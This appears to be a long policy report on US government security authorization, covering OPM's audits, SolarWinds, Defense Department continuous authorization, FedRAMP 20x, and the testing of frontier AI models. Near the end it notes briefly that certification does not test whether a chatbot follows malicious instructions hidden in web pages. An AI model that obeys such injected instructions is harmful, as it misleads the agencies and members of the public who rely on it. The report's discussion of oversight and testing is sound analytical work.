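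Esser blamed the delays partly on a lack of consequences. The offices that owned the systems had to arrange and pay for each authorization, and nothing happened to them if they didn't. The auditors had recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the systems in violation, but OPM shut down none. (The inspector general's own office was a co-owner of one of the 11, a system for tracking audit recommendations.)

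These figures do not show that the missing authorizations caused the breach. To establish cause, an investigator would have to identify a weakness that the attackers used and that a timely review would have led OPM to fix. The connection is also less direct because OPM's authorizations were in relatively good order during at least part of the attack campaign. The auditors had criticized the quality of OPM's authorization packages in 2010, but by fiscal year 2012 they were satisfied enough to drop the issue. Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016) reported a finding by the government's computer emergency team that OPM had been under sustained attack since at least 2012.

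Investigators also disagreed about whether OPM could have stopped the attack. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) said that an attack this advanced "may have been impossible to prevent" even on the best-protected network. Republicans on the House oversight committee concluded that basic security measures could have limited or even prevented it.

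One of those measures was to require an identity card as well as a password. By late 2014, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. Representative Jason Chaffetz, who led the House investigation, said that only 1 percent of users needed a card to access OPM's systems. He may have been counting something different or describing an earlier date.

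The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that an expired authorization is a sign the agency has stopped looking for weaknesses. The inspector general's office said in a later audit, quoted in GovCon Wire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017), that a system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure but is much more likely to have unidentified weaknesses.

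At OPM, monitoring could not make up for this. The agency scanned its servers every month, but some scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials, and others skipped servers. Another tool was supposed to combine security alerts from across the agency but received data from only 80 percent of the major systems. OPM had no accurate list of its servers and databases, so it could not know what else the tools were missing. The auditors therefore refused to let the agency use OMB's new policy as grounds for skipping reviews. Esser said the auditors expected OPM to reauthorize every system every three years until it had a mature monitoring program.

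In April 2015, OPM's chief information officer instead extended all expired authorizations, and those due to expire by September 2016, while the agency moved its systems to new infrastructure. The auditors called the decision "extremely poor" and warned that it could leave up to 23 systems without a thorough assessment. OPM soon scrapped the modernization project, according to FedScoop's *Audit*, and the systems stayed where they were.

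In fiscal year 2016, OPM ran an "authorization sprint" to catch up. Federal News Network reported that 18 major systems still lacked a current authorization at the next annual audit. The auditors also found that the sprint's assessors lacked enough accurate information to make valid decisions about risk, and that testing of OPM's main networks had probably missed detectable vulnerabilities. OPM may therefore have authorized some systems without understanding them much better than before.

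### What SolarWinds showed about scanning

OPM had failed to carry out checks that were supposed to be routine. The SolarWinds compromise was different because routine checks would not have found it.

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds. The US government later linked the attackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the updates and distributed them from March onward. Nearly 18,000 customers received the code, and the attackers used it to go further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December, after discovering that it was a victim itself.

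A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a computer with a list of known flaws, and no list included this one before December. A server with the malicious update would have looked like a well-maintained server running a current, properly signed version of Orion. A score like AWARE would have added no points for the hidden code. The score might even have been better for administrators who installed the update promptly, although delaying it could have avoided the attack. A three-year assessment would probably have missed the code too, since an assessor would normally treat a signed update from an approved supplier as evidence of good practice.

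To catch this kind of attack, an agency has to watch how its systems behave. It might notice a management server contacting an unfamiliar address, or an administrator's account logging in from an unusual place. This is closer to the threat monitoring TaoSecurity called for in 2009. CDM was meant to cover such activity in its third area, network security, but agencies were slow to reach it. In 2025, 21 of the 23 agencies in GAO's survey still had not fully implemented the program's network security and data protection tools.

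An accurate inventory would still have helped once FireEye disclosed the attack. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions of Orion immediately, so each agency had to find where it was running the program. In the month when SolarWinds began distributing the malicious updates, Homeland Security's dashboard contained only 24 percent of the required software data. The department could not have relied on the dashboard to find every copy of Orion, though its components may have had fuller records of their own.

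### Which metrics changed behavior

OMB (2014) reported that average compliance with federal security requirements had risen from 73 percent in fiscal year 2012 to 81 percent in 2013. Attackers were already targeting OPM in those years. Like State's site averages, the government-wide average could rise while one agency with extremely sensitive data remained exposed.

Inspectors general later adopted a maturity scale with five levels: ad hoc, defined, consistently implemented, managed and measurable, and optimized. They generally consider a program effective when it reaches the fourth level. The scale was an improvement on asking whether an agency had a monitoring program, since an agency with a written strategy but no working tools would score low. But it measures processes, and an agency could manage those well and still install the malicious Orion update.

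An annual rating, even a more refined one, also gives the people running a system little reason to act if a bad rating has no consequences. OPM's auditors had reported serious weaknesses every year since 2007, before the maturity scale existed, and said their recommendations "appeared to garner little attention". Of the 27 recommendations in their 2015 audit, 21 were at least a year old. OPM began to give security more attention after the breach, under pressure from Congress and the public.

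AWARE affected what agencies worked on, though not always usefully. Homeland Security told agencies to check their computers against both federal benchmarks and their own approved exceptions, which reflect what each agency needs to do its work. The FAA had documented its exceptions for only three of 19 operating systems. It was retiring some of the other 16, and its staff told GAO that the rest were a low priority because the federal AWARE score didn't take exceptions into account. With limited staff, the Indian Health Service chose to check only against its own exceptions, because it found those results more useful.

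CISA tried a much narrower measure in November 2021. Its directive 22-01 requires civilian agencies to fix each flaw in a CISA catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, by a stated date. The default deadline was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those with identifiers assigned before 2021. Administrators therefore know what to repair and by when, and CISA can see which agencies are late. An overall risk score gives much less guidance, because many repairs could lower it and none has a deadline.

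The available figures suggest that the deadlines helped. CISA said in 2023 that agencies were fixing the flaws in the catalog nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. But this uncontrolled comparison covers only the period after the directive took effect, so it doesn't show whether repairs became faster. CISA puts a flaw in the catalog because attackers are using it, so administrators would probably have hurried to fix many of these flaws anyway.

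A proper test would compare similar flaws before and after November 2021, ideally using organizations that the directive did not bind as a comparison group. CDM would be a poor source for the earlier period because in 2020 the tools at all three agencies that GAO examined recorded when they first detected a flaw, but not when anyone repaired it.

Even a fast repair may come too late, because CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, and a patch does not remove an intruder who got in earlier. In the SolarWinds case, the malicious updates circulated for about nine months before anyone could have cataloged them.

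## 2018 to 2026: approving the software pipeline in defense

Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that builds its own applications, could have a new version ready within hours, but under the usual rules a significant change could require another review. On April 18, 2018, Air Force authorizing official Lauren Knausenberger signed a memo giving the unit an ongoing authorization suited to that pace. Bryon Kroger, who helped lead the work, called it a "continuous authority to operate", and the name spread through the Defense Department.

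Carroll quotes a podcast episode featuring Kroger in which a former intelligence officer said they believed civilians had died while critical software fixes waited for an ATO. This is one person's belief, and Carroll does not identify the incidents, but it helps explain why the reformers cared so much about speed.

Rise8's *History* gives the fullest account of Kessel Run's approval. Kroger founded Rise8 after leaving the Air Force. The first two applications, Raven and Marauder, ran on the military's secret-level network. Other agencies had already shortened their approvals. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, had an "ATO in a day". By Rise8's account, Kessel Run was the first to assess every layer of the software at this speed, and it could produce a complete authorization package for each release in real time. The unit no longer needed a new signature for every update,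 but it still produced the evidence an official would have wanted before signing.

### What the 2022 memo required

In February 2022, the Defense Department issued a memo setting common rules for these approvals. The department conceded that it had focused on obtaining authorizations and had fallen short on monitoring systems afterwards. An authorizing official now had to demonstrate three things to get continuous authorization to operate (cATO) for a system.

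The first was continuous monitoring of every security control, including those inherited from shared services. Automated checks had to run as close to real time as feasible. Manual checks could run less often but had to be part of the plan. All results had to feed a dashboard for the authorizing official, who also needed a view across every system in their area of responsibility because military systems depend heavily on one another.

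The second was active cyber defense, the ability to respond to an attack in real or near real time. The memo said that scanning and patching did not meet this standard. The SolarWinds attack had shown the need for such a rule, because scanners could not have caught it.

The third was an approved development pipeline. Teams had to follow one of the department's "reference designs", which are templates for building and releasing software securely, or submit a new design for evaluation. The department wanted protection against human error, unintended code and tampering by suppliers. But approving the pipeline also makes it a more valuable target, since an attacker who controls it may be able to put code into every release without anyone reviewing the result.

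Because the approval has no expiry date, teams no longer rush to renew paperwork every three years, but renewal was also the one occasion when an official had to look at the system again. The approval continues until someone notices a problem and acts on it. The memo gives three examples of grounds for revoking it: poor security found by monitoring or an outside assessment, a change in how much risk the department will tolerate, and an incident resulting from poor security practices. A team that suffered a breach despite following good practice would not clearly fall under any of these, although the list is not exhaustive.

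### What a team has to show

The Defense Department's 2024 evaluation criteria list the evidence applicants need to meet the memo's requirements. They cover teams that run their software on their own platform, as the Air Force's Platform One does, and teams that build software to run elsewhere. The Forge, for example, makes software for Navy ships, each of which has its own ATO, so the Navy needs agreements for sending software to the ships and test results back to the developers.

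In addition to the dashboards and penetration tests already described, assessors ask for evidence such as the following.

| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Control gates, the automated checks that can stop a release | What opens and closes each gate, with a demonstration or screenshots |
| Software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program | An automatic export for each application, and how the team uses the list when a new flaw becomes public |
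| Monitoring schedule | How often the team checks each control, from every second for some automated checks to once a year for some manual ones |
| Training | That all team members have the training their role requires and know what to do when a gate closes |
| Insider threats | Limits on each person's access, and an active working group with a senior leader in the chair |
| Joining and leaving | That everyone has gone through the set procedures, whatever their rank |

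Suppose a team adds a mapping library to an application for planning flights. The pipeline scans the new version, and if it finds a flaw above the agreed threshold, it blocks the release and alerts the team. Otherwise the new version can go live that day. Three months later, researchers publish a serious flaw in the library. The team searches its bills of materials and finds every application that contains the library.

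The protection the gates give depends on their thresholds, which the department mostly left to others to set. Each military component sets its own risk tolerances, and a team must fix critical flaws within a time "acceptable to the AO", the authorizing official. Two teams could therefore both qualify even if one released software that the other's gates would have blocked. The evidence that the gates work can also be weak. A screenshot or a demonstration on a test system shows that a gate can block a release, but not whether the team still enforces it when a commander is waiting for the update.

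The criteria also describe how a team can lose its approval. When monitoring reveals a problem, the assessor investigates with the cybersecurity service provider, which defends the system against attacks. If the problem exceeds the agreed thresholds, either may start a review, and the department's chief information security officer decides whether to revoke the cATO. The team can return to its original ATO only if the previous authorizing official agrees.

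### Speed without the security work

Rise8 accuses many organizations of obtaining the right to release software continuously "without doing the work". It calls the result "Shadow ATO", after "shadow IT", which is technology employees use without their IT department's knowledge. By its account, approvals came to depend on political favor and the use of particular products. It also says senior leaders talked about certifying people and processes instead of systems, but trusted teams that didn't follow even that looser method.

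Rise8 names no units and gives no figures. It also has an interest, because it promotes its own method of continuous authorization and thinks the department should have consulted practitioners like its founder. The 2022 memo is at least consistent with the charge, since it reserved approval for the department's chief information security officer and called a cATO a "privilege". That would be a natural response if lower-level officials had been granting cATOs too freely. Rise8 claims that most insiders saw the memo as an attempt to clean up existing approvals.

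Rise8's objection to the memo itself is weaker. It argues that requiring a reference design conflicts with NIST's framework, which doesn't favor any technology. The requirement does burden teams with good pipelines of a different kind, but common designs help assessors understand what they are looking at, and the department left a way to propose new ones.

The more serious question is what an official's approval of a pipeline is based on. If every release still comes with current evidence about its controls, as Rise8 says was true at Kessel Run, the official can check whether the process is working. But an official who relies mainly on the team's reputation and training may learn of a weakness only after an incident.

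### What practitioners said about the Air Force process

In the fall of 2024, graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School interviewed 17 military and civilian staff from the Air Force and Navy. Porchia and Finkenstadt (2025), in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*, combined the interviews with published sources to map the Air Force process. They put the usual time for an ATO at six to 18 months, with some cases taking 24. A sequence of 17 tasks in the department's compliance software could take from a few weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the documents. Most staff discovered their mistakes only at the final approval, partly because procedures varied between offices and there was little formal training.

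The study also describes the change from approving releases to approving the process. US Transportation Command puts its shared software platform through a full traditional review, and applications on the platform then inherit about 80 percent of the controls they need. If an application needed 400 controls, its developers would handle only about 80, and the authorizing official would still sign off on those. Sharing controls saves a lot of repeated work, but a mistake in assessing one would affect every application that relies on it. The command aims to approve the release process once and then automatically authorize any update that follows it.

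Active defense proved difficult. Some cybersecurity service providers were used to monitoring physical servers and found that their policies didn't cover cloud platforms. Identifying the gaps and beginning to fix them took six months. A team could therefore meet the department's requirement to work with a provider before the provider knew how to defend the team's platform.

Porchia and Finkenstadt credit continuous authorization with reducing administrative barriers but give no before-and-after figures. They suggest that future researchers use standard measures to compare traditional, fast-track and continuous approvals. (The fast track, an Air Force process that puts more weight on realistic testing and less on documents, has taken as little as five weeks.) Their study includes only 17 interviews, so it is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

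### The missing baseline

For her August 2026 study, Carroll, a former Space Force fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on approval times. She found none, either for the whole process or for any stage of it, so after eight years of continuous authorization there was still no reliable starting point for measuring its effect. She relied instead on government documents, academic papers, testimony, news reports and practitioners' experience.

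The closest thing to a dataset is an internal survey by a cybersecurity firm that has worked on federal assessments since 2016. Across 20 projects, approval took up to 36 months. More than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to government portals. For those that took over a year, one reported cause was unclear or inaccessible expectations from authorizing officials. The survey covers only one firm's projects, and 36 months is the longest case, so these figures don't show how long approval typically takes.

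How long an authorization to operate (ATO) takes depends on when the count starts. A hypothetical company wins a contract in January 2024, learns what the official requires in July, submits a complete package in March 2025 and gets its ATO in June. The program manager would report 17 months, counting from the contract; the contractor 11, counting from the clear requirements; and the authorizing official three, counting from the complete package. Carroll found that the three groups count in these different ways, so an official can truthfully report a fast review while the program manager complains about a slow approval.

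### Looking for a lenient official

Authorizing officials have good reasons to be slow because they answer for data breaches but not for delays. According to Carroll, they can always defend asking for another document, but they may not be able to defend approving a system that attackers later break into. An official can be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and may not understand the technology in each one, so a package that looks complete and familiar is easier to get approved, regardless of how secure the system is.

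The ATO is also the official's main source of leverage. In Carroll's hypothetical drone program, the official insists on every applicable control before approval because the program might stop working on security afterwards. Continuous authorization should ease this worry, since an official who can withdraw an approval keeps some leverage, but only if someone is watching the system and is willing to take it away from its users.

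Program managers face the opposite pressure because their superiors judge them on delivering visible capabilities on time and within budget, while good security is hard to see because it is mostly the absence of failure. The department has no central directory of authorizing officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with differing procedures and paperwork, and their areas of responsibility can overlap. Programs and contractors therefore search informally for an official who will take them on, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping", and they have a reason to prefer one who seems to want fewer documents or a less demanding assessment.

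Some programs are just looking for an official with time. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, found a backlog of more than a year. Carroll does not count how many programs chose an official for being lenient, so her evidence shows that programs have the incentive and opportunity to do this, but not how often they do. She recommends publishing each official's authority and most important controls, which would make the search quicker. It might also make lenient officials easier to find, unless the department standardized the controls at the same time.

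### Faster updates, slow first approvals

Carroll concludes that programs rarely achieve continuous monitoring, which is meant to make up for the weaknesses of a single review. Much of the work is manual, and the few staff who do it also process new authorizations. Security teams sometimes ask for administrative access to applications they don't understand well, and could accidentally cause an outage. Officials commonly issue ATOs of one to three years instead and review a system again when its approval expires.

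Updates then become a problem again, because the rules don't define a significant change precisely. A program manager with an urgent fix can either decide that it is minor and release it, or wait months for a review while users do without it. A working cATO avoids this choice. Carroll found that such reforms made updates significantly faster for programs that already had an ATO, automated pipelines and a relationship with an official, but found no comparable improvement in first approvals.

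The second finding follows partly from the department's own rules, because a team must hold a valid ATO before it can apply for a cATO. A new company still has to find an official, get into the right portals and learn what that official expects. Practitioners told Carroll that these early stages take a disproportionate share of the time, although her chart of the timeline is only illustrative. Kroger was one of her sources, so her account and Rise8's are not entirely independent.

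Reusing an approval for another system can be nearly as hard. The 2024 criteria anticipate reciprocity agreements that let software move from an approved pipeline into other systems. But Carroll reports that officials often can't see that a reusable assessment exists, need the original official's permission to read it, and may then prefer different controls. Program offices frequently give up and write a new package using the old documents.

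The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group, proposed dropping the first approval. Vendors would compete without prior compliance checks and pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military systems because a fine cannot recover stolen secrets or repair a failed mission. She would keep an initial check of the most important controls, then use AI agents to attack the system continuously in search of weaknesses. She acknowledges that the agents could be inaccurate and that staff might trust them too much. Programs would also need a budget for acting on what the agents found.

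### The 2025 construct and section 1521

In 2025, Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up" both the NIST framework and ATOs, which she called "archaic". On September 24, the Defense Department announced the replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Its five phases follow the life of a system:

- **Design:** engineers build security into the architecture.
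- **Build:** developers carry out the design and bring the system to its first usable state.
- **Test:** testers validate and stress the system before it becomes fully operational.
- **Onboard:** automated monitoring starts when the system goes into use.
- **Operations:** staff use live dashboards and alerts to detect and respond to threats.

The construct keeps much of what came before, including automation, reciprocity and continuous monitoring. It also calls for concentrating on critical controls, and if the department publishes those controls, the officials' expectations could become clearer. Almost a year after the announcement, Carroll still thought it too early to judge the results. She expected the construct to help most with cloud applications that fit existing shared services, and doubted how much it would help drones and other equipment in the field. Older systems are another difficulty.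 Extending the construct to them would "really come down to dollars", according to one commentator quoted by AFCEA, an association for defense communications and technology.

Congress tried to change the officials' incentives directly. Section 1521 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials. Carroll also lists provisions for appeals against delayed decisions, written reasons for delays, and reports to Congress twice a year on approvals, denials and staff qualifications. She considers the section the only reform so far that directly changes who is accountable for delay.

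Carroll describes the timelines as "department-wide". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes them more narrowly, as applying to "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications". Both descriptions could be right if officials throughout the department must meet the deadlines, but only for cloud-hosted software. In that case, a drone swarm whose software runs partly on its own hardware might benefit little. The section also doesn't bind officials in the intelligence agencies, whose approval some military systems need.

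A deadline gives an official more reason to avoid delay but does not improve the evidence. An official with too few staff could meet the deadline by approving weak systems or by refusing more systems. The reports to Congress may be more useful than the deadlines, because they could supply the missing baseline if they record how long each decision took and when timing began.

For weapons, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed expanding a demonstration of near real-time monitoring in the fiscal 2027 act.

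### Rules for AI, and an attempt to speed up first approvals

A new department instruction on software took effect on September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction classes code written by AI as "unverified input". Such code must go through the same reviews and security tests as any other code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams also have to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. If someone later finds that a model tends to introduce a certain flaw, the record should show which programs to check.

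Before deploying a system that uses AI in operation, military components must verify that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and they must then continuously monitor its performance against those benchmarks. Components themselves determine the risks and safeguards for each use, so the value of the monitoring will depend on how well they choose the benchmarks.

The Army has begun to address the wait for a first approval. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a service, due to start on October 23, 2026, that lets companies submit code for AI scanning before they have a contract. Some Army organizations had refused even to talk to vendors without an ATO. The process can now take months, and Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to get a "green check mark" within minutes.

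That is a goal the Army has not shown it can meet. A quick scan would still help a new vendor find and fix flaws early, without first learning the government's security practices. But an ATO also covers the people who will use the software, their procedures and the mission, none of which a scanner can find in the code.

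## 2011 to 2026: cloud services, monthly reports and FedRAMP 20x

Civilian agencies have been trying to speed up first approvals of commercial products since 2011, when OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). It covers cloud services, which agencies rent from vendors and use over the internet. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes read the same federal requirements differently. Under FedRAMP, which GSA runs, a vendor goes through one full assessment that other agencies can reuse. Of the government's approval programs, FedRAMP is the closest to what AI models would need, because in both cases private companies keep changing products that many others depend on.

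### Sharing an assessment

For most of FedRAMP's history, a vendor could apply to a joint board of three departments or find an agency willing to sponsor it. A sponsored vendor writes a security plan and hires an accredited firm to test its controls. The sponsor reviews the results and issues an authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP's office then checks the assessment and lists the service in an online marketplace. Other agencies can rely on the same package when they issue their own ATOs.

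This kind of reciprocity seems to have worked better in FedRAMP than in the military, where officials often can't find or read each other's assessments. According to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), 24 large agencies held 1,478 authorizations for FedRAMP services in April 2023, up from 926 in July 2019. That is about five authorizations for each of the 300 services in the marketplace. Nine agencies also reported using cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, although OMB required it.

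The sponsoring agency does most of the government's work, and every later customer benefits, so agencies have a reason to wait for another agency to do it. Four vendors told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor, partly because agencies wanted the service without the cost of sponsoring it.

### Monthly reports and permission to change

After approval, the vendor scans its service every month and gives agencies the results, along with an updated list of unfixed weaknesses. An assessment firm retests controls once a year. Under the older rules, the vendor needs an agency official's approval before making most significant changes.

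Monthly reports give an agency far more recent evidence than a review every three years, provided its staff have time to read them. Six agencies had at least 100 FedRAMP authorizations each in 2023, and monthly reports on 100 services come to 1,200 a year.

The rule on changes caused long delays. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in 2023 that approval of a significant change often took 4 to 12 months. At that pace, a vendor that made one such change every quarter would have had government customers one to four versions behind. FedRAMP (2025) conceded that a few overburdened agency security teams were holding up new features for the whole government.

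Many vendors built separate government versions of their products instead. FedRAMP described these as less effective and more expensive than the commercial versions, yet they made up nearly all the services it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Advance approval protected agencies from unreviewed changes, but it also kept them on older software.

### What an authorization cost

GAO sent a questionnaire to six agencies and 13 vendors about authorizations from 2020 to 2022. Most gave only estimates because they had not fully tracked their spending. Five agencies gave figures for 59 services they had sponsored. Nearly all the figures were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, with a few as low as $12,000 and one at $706,000. Eight vendors reported costs of $300,000 to $3.7 million each, totaling $12.4 million.

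The agencies' range is less detailed than it appears, because for 47 of the 59 services the agency supplied only an average. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, estimated $380,000 for each of its 27 services. The vendors also included different expenses in their figures. One reported $367,000 for the assessment firm alone, while another's $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. GAO did not choose its sample to represent all agencies and vendors.

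These figures are little help in estimating the cost of monitoring, because only Homeland Security included annual reassessments. In July 2024, OMB told agencies to report what they spent on issuing authorizations. GAO closed its recommendation on cost tracking because of that instruction, before anyone could tell from the new data whether costs had fallen.

### Microsoft's government cloud

Agencies could use a service under their own authorization while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. ProPublica investigated one such case, GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud products for highly sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorized it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the authorization package that April.

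FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, starting with email. By October 2023, they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but still did not have the diagrams they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and its liaison with FedRAMP complained that there was no standard for the diagrams. Reviewers countered that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. A former reviewer said that two assessment firms had privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft was paying both firms, as FedRAMP requires of vendors, so they had a reason to avoid confronting it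 directly.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team had reasoned that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

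FedRAMP knew little more about GCC High's encryption than it had in 2020, but refusing had become much harder as other agencies and defense contractors adopted the product. An early cap on the number of users might have preserved the option to refuse, and it would have been much easier to impose in 2020, before other agencies followed the Justice Department.

The case also exposed a disagreement about FedRAMP's job. A 2024 White House memo called for an expert program that could check vendors' security claims. GSA has since told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide. That leaves the decision to the officials who accept the risk, although many agencies lack the staff to examine a product as complicated as GCC High.

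### FedRAMP 20x and its automatic checks

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a process in which vendors supply machine-readable evidence instead of long written descriptions of their controls. The evidence is organized around key security indicators, which FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators* introduced as summaries of the security capabilities a service should have. The indicators correspond to controls in the NIST catalog.

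An indicator might require every administrator to log in with a hardware key as well as a password. Under the older process, the vendor would describe this policy in its security plan, and an assessor might check a sample of accounts. Under 20x, the vendor's software could query the list of accounts and report how many administrators had a key. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required checks of machines and software at least every seven days or every three days, depending on the level of certification, and other checks every three months. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second pilot required automation for at least 70 percent of the indicators.

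An automatic check can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. If the software queries a list of 400 administrators but misses 20 contractors on a separate list, none of whom has a key, it could report 100 percent compliance every three days when the true figure is 95 percent. iPost had a similar problem with computers its scanners did not reach. FedRAMP warns assessors that a "green status" can hide missing accounts and tells them to examine the logic and coverage of each check, which may mean reading the code. Assessors therefore need engineering skills they often did not need when the evidence was mostly documents.

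Preparing the evidence also takes a lot of work at first. Schellman, an assessment firm, calls machine-readable documentation the biggest bottleneck for most vendors converting from the older process. It says vendors can then replace the annual rush of reporting with quarterly check-ins and evidence they keep up to date.

### Notice instead of permission

OMB's 2024 memo told FedRAMP to let vendors make changes without advance approval for each one. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) offered this option to services that had gone through the older process. Those services must adopt it from January 2027, with a grace period until June. The vendor categorizes each change and records its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. The categories and notice periods below come from FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

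| Type of change | Example | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Installing ordinary patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customer data, where existing features do not | Notify agencies at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then after finishing and after verification |
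| Change of certification class | Moving a service to a higher class | Get a new assessment |

As with the Defense Department's continuous authorization, an official accepts in advance that the system will change. The agency can still withdraw its own authorization if it objects to a change, but 30 business days is about six weeks, a short time to replace a service that a whole department uses. As part of a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can again require a particular vendor to get changes approved in advance. Vendors can make emergency changes first and report them afterwards.

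### Results and staffing by late 2026

FedRAMP's older process became much faster before 20x replaced any of it. At the start of fiscal year 2025, nearly 90 services were waiting and final authorization took more than a year. FedRAMP completed 131 authorizations that year, compared with about 350 in the previous 13 years, and cut the final review to under 30 days. Part of the gain came from narrowing the review, as FedRAMP's board let staff focus on whether agencies had the information they needed instead of trying to eliminate all risk. The totals therefore do not show whether FedRAMP could find a weak service as reliably as before.

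The new process opened later than planned. FedRAMP received 26 complete applications in the first 20x pilot, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, but reviewed only 13 during that phase. It had hoped to open 20x to all vendors by March 2026, but the first route, an entry-level certification called Class A, opened on August 3 (FedRAMP, 2026). Classes B and C roughly replace the old low- and moderate-impact levels.

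*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports seven Class A certifications and one full Class C certification by early November. Another 12 services had pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. FedRAMP said agencies were using the pilot products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this. In July, it had removed figures on authorization reuse from its public marketplace, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the program is achieving its main purpose.

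The older process will overlap with 20x for some time. Secureframe, a compliance software company, gives June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under the older process. Existing certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028 unless FedRAMP decides otherwise.

FedRAMP has few people to manage all this. ProPublica reported a staff of roughly two dozen and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. The program began fiscal year 2026 with nearly ten vacancies and called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk. GSA put the director, Pete Waterman, on leave for several weeks in August 2026 over comments about preferential hiring of veterans, according to Will's *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (2026).

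Software can collect evidence with few staff, but people still have to respond to problems. In July 2026, FedRAMP tested whether it could reach vendors through their security contacts. The providers of ten certified services, about 1 percent, answered none of its messages, even after FedRAMP asked their agency customers for help. FedRAMP began steps to revoke their certifications.

Better evidence from vendors will not help much until agencies can act on it, and agencies are not fully prepared either. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to finish setting up continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

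### What certification covers for AI products

FedRAMP began prioritizing certain AI services in August 2025 and added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list in September. By November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B, and Anthropic had products in the certification process. Perplexity received the first full Class C certification. Its system, which answers questions using live web searches, is now available to GSA and the Department of Agriculture.

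For these products, certification gives an agency evidence about how the vendor protects data, controls access and handles vulnerabilities. This is important when employees may paste sensitive records into a chatbot. But the indicators summarize security capabilities, and the change rules classify the AI examples by what happens to customer data. Neither tests whether the model gives accurate answers or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

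Suppose an agency uses a certified chatbot to answer 1,000 questions a day about benefits, and the vendor switches it to a new model. If the switch sends no customer data to a new service, the vendor would probably treat it as an adaptive change and could wait ten business days before telling the agency. By then the model would have answered 10,000 questions. If it misstated the eligibility rules in one answer in 20, it would have given 500 wrong answers while the service still met every security indicator.

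The agency's authorizing official could require tests of the chatbot's answers as a condition of the agency's own ATO. But to run those tests before the public used the new model, the agency would need to negotiate earlier notice than FedRAMP requires.

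## 2023 to 2025: testing frontier models before release

FedRAMP does not test a model's answers, so an agency that wants to know how a chatbot behaves has to rely largely on the developer. Developers first took on this testing voluntarily. In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with outside experts. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States set up a counterpart at NIST. (The British body has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025.)

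UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, describes a three-tier testing plan. Automated tests would take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they produced a worrying result, testers would spend one to two weeks probing the model by hand. A large jump in ability would justify several weeks of expert work, possibly including trials that compared people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. The institute thought the science of evaluation was too new for its own results to certify a model as safe. It also thought a better system would include retesting models after significant changes, such as a connection to new tools.

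### Capability thresholds

Testers also need to know which results should delay a release. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, most of which set capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, that would make a model too risky to release without extra safeguards.

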